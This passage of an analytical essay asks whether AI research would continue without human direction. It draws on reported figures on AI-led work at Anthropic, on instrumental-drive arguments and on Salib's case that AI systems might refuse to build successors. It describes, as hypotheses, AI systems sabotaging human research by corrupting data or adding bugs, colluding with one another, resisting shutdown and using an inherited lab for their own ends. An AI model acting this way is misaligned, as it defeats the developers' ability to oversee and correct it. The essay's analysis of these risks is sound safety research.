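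A ban needs to start early, because better algorithms make compliance harder to check each year, but people would not want one until they had enough. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and some estimates that Barnett cites are far higher. At the highest, 60-fold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only one chip within three years, before people in Jones's example with *γ* at 2 would want to stop. If people wanted to stop only after 40 years, as with logarithmic utility, a ban might have to cover ordinary computers.

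## Whether AI systems would continue without human direction

Governments would not need to ban AI research if it stopped by itself once people lost interest. Whether it would stop depends on how much of the research still needs people. Research involves three roles: doing the work, choosing the questions, and wanting the result. Different people fill these roles at a drug company, where technicians run the tests, senior scientists choose which disease to study, and patients and shareholders want the drug.

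AI progress can plateau even if machines do all the work, but only if people remain the ones who choose the questions and want the results, or if machines do not take over these roles when people withdraw.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on the first role. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude models perform. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

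Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how important each one is. If progress depends on a few decisions that only people can make, Claude could lead 99 per cent of the tasks and still be unable to continue alone.

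METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

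METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that one could argue, from public models alone, that there was a single jump and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. That may be why Epoch AI's index shows a steady rise. Anthropic's employees estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. Either they overestimate the model's help, or progress depends largely on things other than their output.

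Outsiders can't easily check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

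In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

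*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a more independent test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since, but the studies show that an agent can complete every technical step without producing research that experts accept.

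### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research involves deciding what to try, and AI has made some progress there too. Anthropic compared the next steps people chose during research sessions with those its models would have chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

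A model that picks a better next step is still working on a project someone else chose. The same summary reports that people remained better at judging which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end. OpenAI likewise says "people still set our research priorities". To reach AL5, a system would have to find a problem without help, solve it, and put the solution into use.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took METR's report to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That could change soon. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, and thezvi says a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR reported no significant bottlenecks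 that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had removed the analysis behind that finding too.

The Decoder summarises three possible futures described by Anthropic. In the first, the current trend in AI progress stalls. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people keep setting its direction, so that a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path. If research always depended on human direction, a loss of human interest would end progress soon after the last approved project finished.

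The plateau hypothesis assumes that AI does most paid work, and choosing research questions is paid work. Companies may keep people in charge of that choice for longer than they keep them in most jobs, because they want control over what their AI becomes. If they don't, AI would choose the questions too, and people would contribute only the demand for the results.

### Why a system might seek more capability

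None of these measurements covers what would motivate an AI system to continue without human direction. Claude leads a task at Anthropic because the company wants the task done. If people stopped asking for work, a system could still continue because of a standing instruction or a goal it had acquired in training.

Becoming more capable would probably help an AI system do whatever it is supposed to do, whether that is curing a disease, making paper clips or running a railway, so it could have a reason to improve itself even if it didn't value capability for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as improving themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014).

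*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes for this reason that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It adds that they would correct whatever is a flaw by their own standards, which might include a trait their developers valued. Its guess is that models in 2025 didn't yet have a real preference to be different. A chatbot's statement that it would like a better memory is poor evidence of such a preference, because chatbots also say they are hungry.

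The pressure to improve is strongest for goals without an end, such as making as many paper clips as possible, but a goal with an end can create it too. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) gives the example of an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room. It could spend a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work, because it can never be completely certain that it hasn't missed a speck.

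A goal gives a system little reason to improve itself if the system can already achieve it and accepts a result that is good enough. Suppose a cleaning system is 99.9 per cent sure that a room is clean, and a more capable version would be 99.99 per cent sure. The system has a reason to improve if its instructions are to be as certain as possible, but not if they are to stop at 99 per cent. A deadline also reduces the incentive, since a system with one hour left has no time to redesign itself. So does a fixed budget, provided the system treats the budget as part of the task and not as an obstacle to get round.

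Even a limited goal can give an AI system reason to become more capable. "Cure every cancer" has a clear end, but no present system can do it, so a system with that goal would have good reason to improve. So would an AI that must keep a company ahead of its competitors or defend a country's computers against attack, because the standard it must meet rises whenever the other side improves. A satisfied ruler who kept AI only for cooking, farming and medicine at today's level could therefore give it goals that create no pressure for progress, but this would be harder if the ruler also needed AI for defence.

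### Why a system might refuse

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI also apply to an AI that could build something more capable than itself. He writes of AI systems having fears and wants, but says that readers can take this as shorthand for how they would act. His argument has four steps:

1. High capability is compatible with almost any goal, so a successor might pursue something different from what its maker wants.
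2. Whatever it pursued, the successor would have reason to protect itself and take resources, including those its maker uses.
3. Nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals, and AI systems would find this about as hard as people do.
4. A system that understands this will decline to build a successor until it has solved the problem.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable system to collect steel for it. The steel collector finds useful metal in the computers that run the paper clip AI and starts taking them apart. The paper clip AI tries to switch the steel collector off, but the steel collector is more capable and destroys it.

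The paper clip AI might instead give its successor a copy of its own goal. This fails if the goal is to maximise the number of clips the system itself makes, because the two systems would then compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens elsewhere in the world.

Developers could give the two systems the same measure of success and credit both for every clip, but training can produce goals that differ from that measure. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because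 it had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

In the same way, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but by a process the original didn't value. The original also couldn't simply copy its goal into the successor, because a goal learned in training is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

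Whether this leads to a plateau depends on which abilities come first. A system might learn to recognise the danger, improve itself and control a successor's goals in any order. If it recognises the danger first, it waits until it can also do the other two. If it learns only to improve itself before it recognises the danger, it improves for a while and then stops. If it can control a successor's goals before it recognises the danger, it never needs to stop.

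Salib thinks that recognising the danger of advanced AI is easier than improving AI systems, and that controlling their goals is hardest. Most people can follow the argument about dangerous AI, a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody can guarantee an advanced system's goals. He therefore predicts that capability will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

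### When refusing makes sense

Salib's argument is strongest for a system that already expects to achieve its goal. Let *p* be the system's chance of success if it stays as it is, and *q* its chance if it builds a more capable successor with the same goal. Let *r* be the chance that the successor has a different goal, and assume the original goal fails if it does. Building the successor is worthwhile if (1 − *r*) · *q* is greater than *p*, so the highest risk worth taking is 1 − *p*/*q*.

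| The system's position | Chance of success unchanged (*p*) | Chance with a loyal successor (*q*) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal almost achieved | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| Goal likely | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| Goal likely, but rivals are about to overtake it | 20% | 99% | 80% |
| Goal mostly out of reach | 5% | 90% | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an AI's refusal to build a successor depends on its chance of succeeding without one, as well as on its fear of losing control. An AI that keeps a contented household comfortable would turn down even a tiny risk. One that must cure every cancer might build a successor it expected to lose control of, because it would probably fail otherwise. The goals that create the most pressure to improve therefore also make a system most willing to take that risk.

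### Solving alignment first

An AI system that could guarantee its successor's goals would have no reason to refuse to build one. Salib accepts this, so the plateau he describes lasts only until AI learns how to guarantee those goals. He argues that this will take longer than learning to improve AI, because few capable systems are aligned, and anyone looking for an aligned one will find many unsafe designs first.

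That supports the order in which the abilities arrive, but not the length of the wait. Human-level systems could run in very large numbers. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform, according to Mint. If a million systems worked on the problem without rest, a wait of decades might shrink to years. Salib himself warns that millions of human-level systems working together could amount to superintelligence. A refusal would then look like a short dip in the index rather than a lasting plateau, unless the problem has no solution.

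### Making smaller changes

Readers of Salib's shorter version objected that a system could improve without building a new mind. It could install faster chips, add a calculator or search engine, train narrow programs to help it, or make copies that delete themselves after each task. If it changed its own code, it could do so gradually, checking each change and keeping backups.

Salib agrees that some of these changes carry less risk, but he thinks they are also less likely to transform what a system can do. He also doubts that backups would help, because a system whose goals had changed would try to keep the new ones and so wouldn't restore the old version. Even an increase in speed could change a system's priorities, since one running a thousand times faster has different opportunities from a slow one.

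The point about backups is weaker than it looks, because the changed system needn't control them. An unchanged copy could test each new version and be able to delete it. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar regime, in which trusted systems would check slightly stronger ones. Risk would still build up over many small changes. If each of 100 changes had a 0.1 per cent chance of altering the system's goals unnoticed, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent. By the table's arithmetic, that is close to the limit for a system already 90 per cent sure of success.

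Much of the recent progress in AI has come from better training methods, more computing power and longer reasoning, none of which produced a new kind of mind. A cautious system could make large gains through changes of this size, so fear of a successor would probably slow progress more often than stop it.

### Fear of rival systems

A system that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. In the table, an approaching rival raises the risk worth taking from 9 to 80 per cent. The rival could be the developer's next model. People usually stop running an old model when they have a better one, so refusing to help with a successor may not save a system from replacement.

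Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, identical copies could predict each other's decisions, and the first systems able to improve themselves would be few. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to prevent people from building something dangerous to both people and the existing AI systems. This would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, with the AI systems being the ones unwilling to see AI advance further.

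But showing code helps only if the other system can understand it well enough to predict what the code's owner will do, and Salib concedes that this may be hard. The same problem of interpretation prevents a system from reading its successor's goals. An AI that could read a rival's intentions in its code could probably inspect a successor in the same way, and would then have less to fear from building one.

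Other developers would also probably build similar systems soon after the first, because the leading developers follow one another closely. Copies of one company's model might cooperate easily, but they would have to trust models from other companies and countries, which their developers could retrain at any time.

### Training systems to do the work

AI systems may never face the choice that Salib describes. Developers can train them to do AI research as they train them for any other task, and a system with no lasting goals of its own has none that a successor could threaten. A chess program, for example, can play very well without having any goals about later versions. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no model of their own goals to improve AI. He considers this a serious danger, but leaves it out of his argument because the systems wouldn't be improving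 themselves in his sense.

When Salib wrote in 2024, GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a more capable one but wasn't very good at machine learning research. Later models are much better at it, so the abilities have arrived in the order he expected. He also predicted that models would refuse to do this research, but as of 2026 they haven't. Claude now leads a quarter of the work on its own successors at Anthropic, and METR finds that AI has made that work faster.

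Salib could answer that these systems aren't yet at human level in everything and have little control over what they do. They may also have goals that a successor wouldn't harm. A model whose main goal is to get its users' work done well has no reason to object to a better model doing it. Future systems with more freedom and more stable goals might behave differently. But developers would notice a model that refused to help with AI research and would probably retrain it, so cooperative models have an advantage as long as people want progress.

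### When people stop asking but leave the process running

Suppose the owners of an AI laboratory have everything they want and lose interest in it, but leave it open. Its agents have a standing instruction to produce a more capable model each year, and a trust pays for the electricity.

Without human direction, research by the AI systems of late 2026 would soon stop. Claude leads tasks, but somebody has to write the prompts, and The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If code needs a person's approval and nobody gives it, the agents have nothing to do. Because every approval causes delay, competition gives companies a reason to remove this requirement, and they could do so. If a laboratory had already removed it, its research would continue after its owners left.

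Once AI systems can choose their own questions, the effect of human indifference depends on whether research continues by default. Progress ends if each new model needs a decision that indifferent owners don't make, but it goes on if the research continues until someone cancels it. Owners would have a slight reason to cancel it, since they could save the electricity or use the chips for something they enjoyed, but a rich enough owner might not bother.

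Salib's argument is weaker for a system whose only goal is to produce a more capable model. Such a system succeeds whatever goals its successor has, whereas one whose goal is to bend metal fails if its successor's goal is to cast it. Progress could still stop later, because a successor might acquire other goals in training and refuse to build the next system for the reasons Salib gives. It could then use the laboratory and budget it had inherited for its own purposes.

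Whether an AI system continues also depends on its instructions. If it is told to raise a score to 200 and then stop, the score would plateau at 200. An instruction to keep improving AI has no endpoint, and a system that followed it rigidly would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't improve AI while it isn't running.

The laboratory would still be limited by money and hardware. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years, leaving less computing power for research. To continue longer, the laboratory would need suppliers who still made chips, and either an income or machines that could produce what it needed. If AI did most paid work, firms run by AI could provide all of this even if no person took an interest.

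Progress would therefore not stop just because the owners lost interest. To stop it, the owners of every laboratory able to continue would have to cancel the instruction, end the funding or require a person's approval for each new model.
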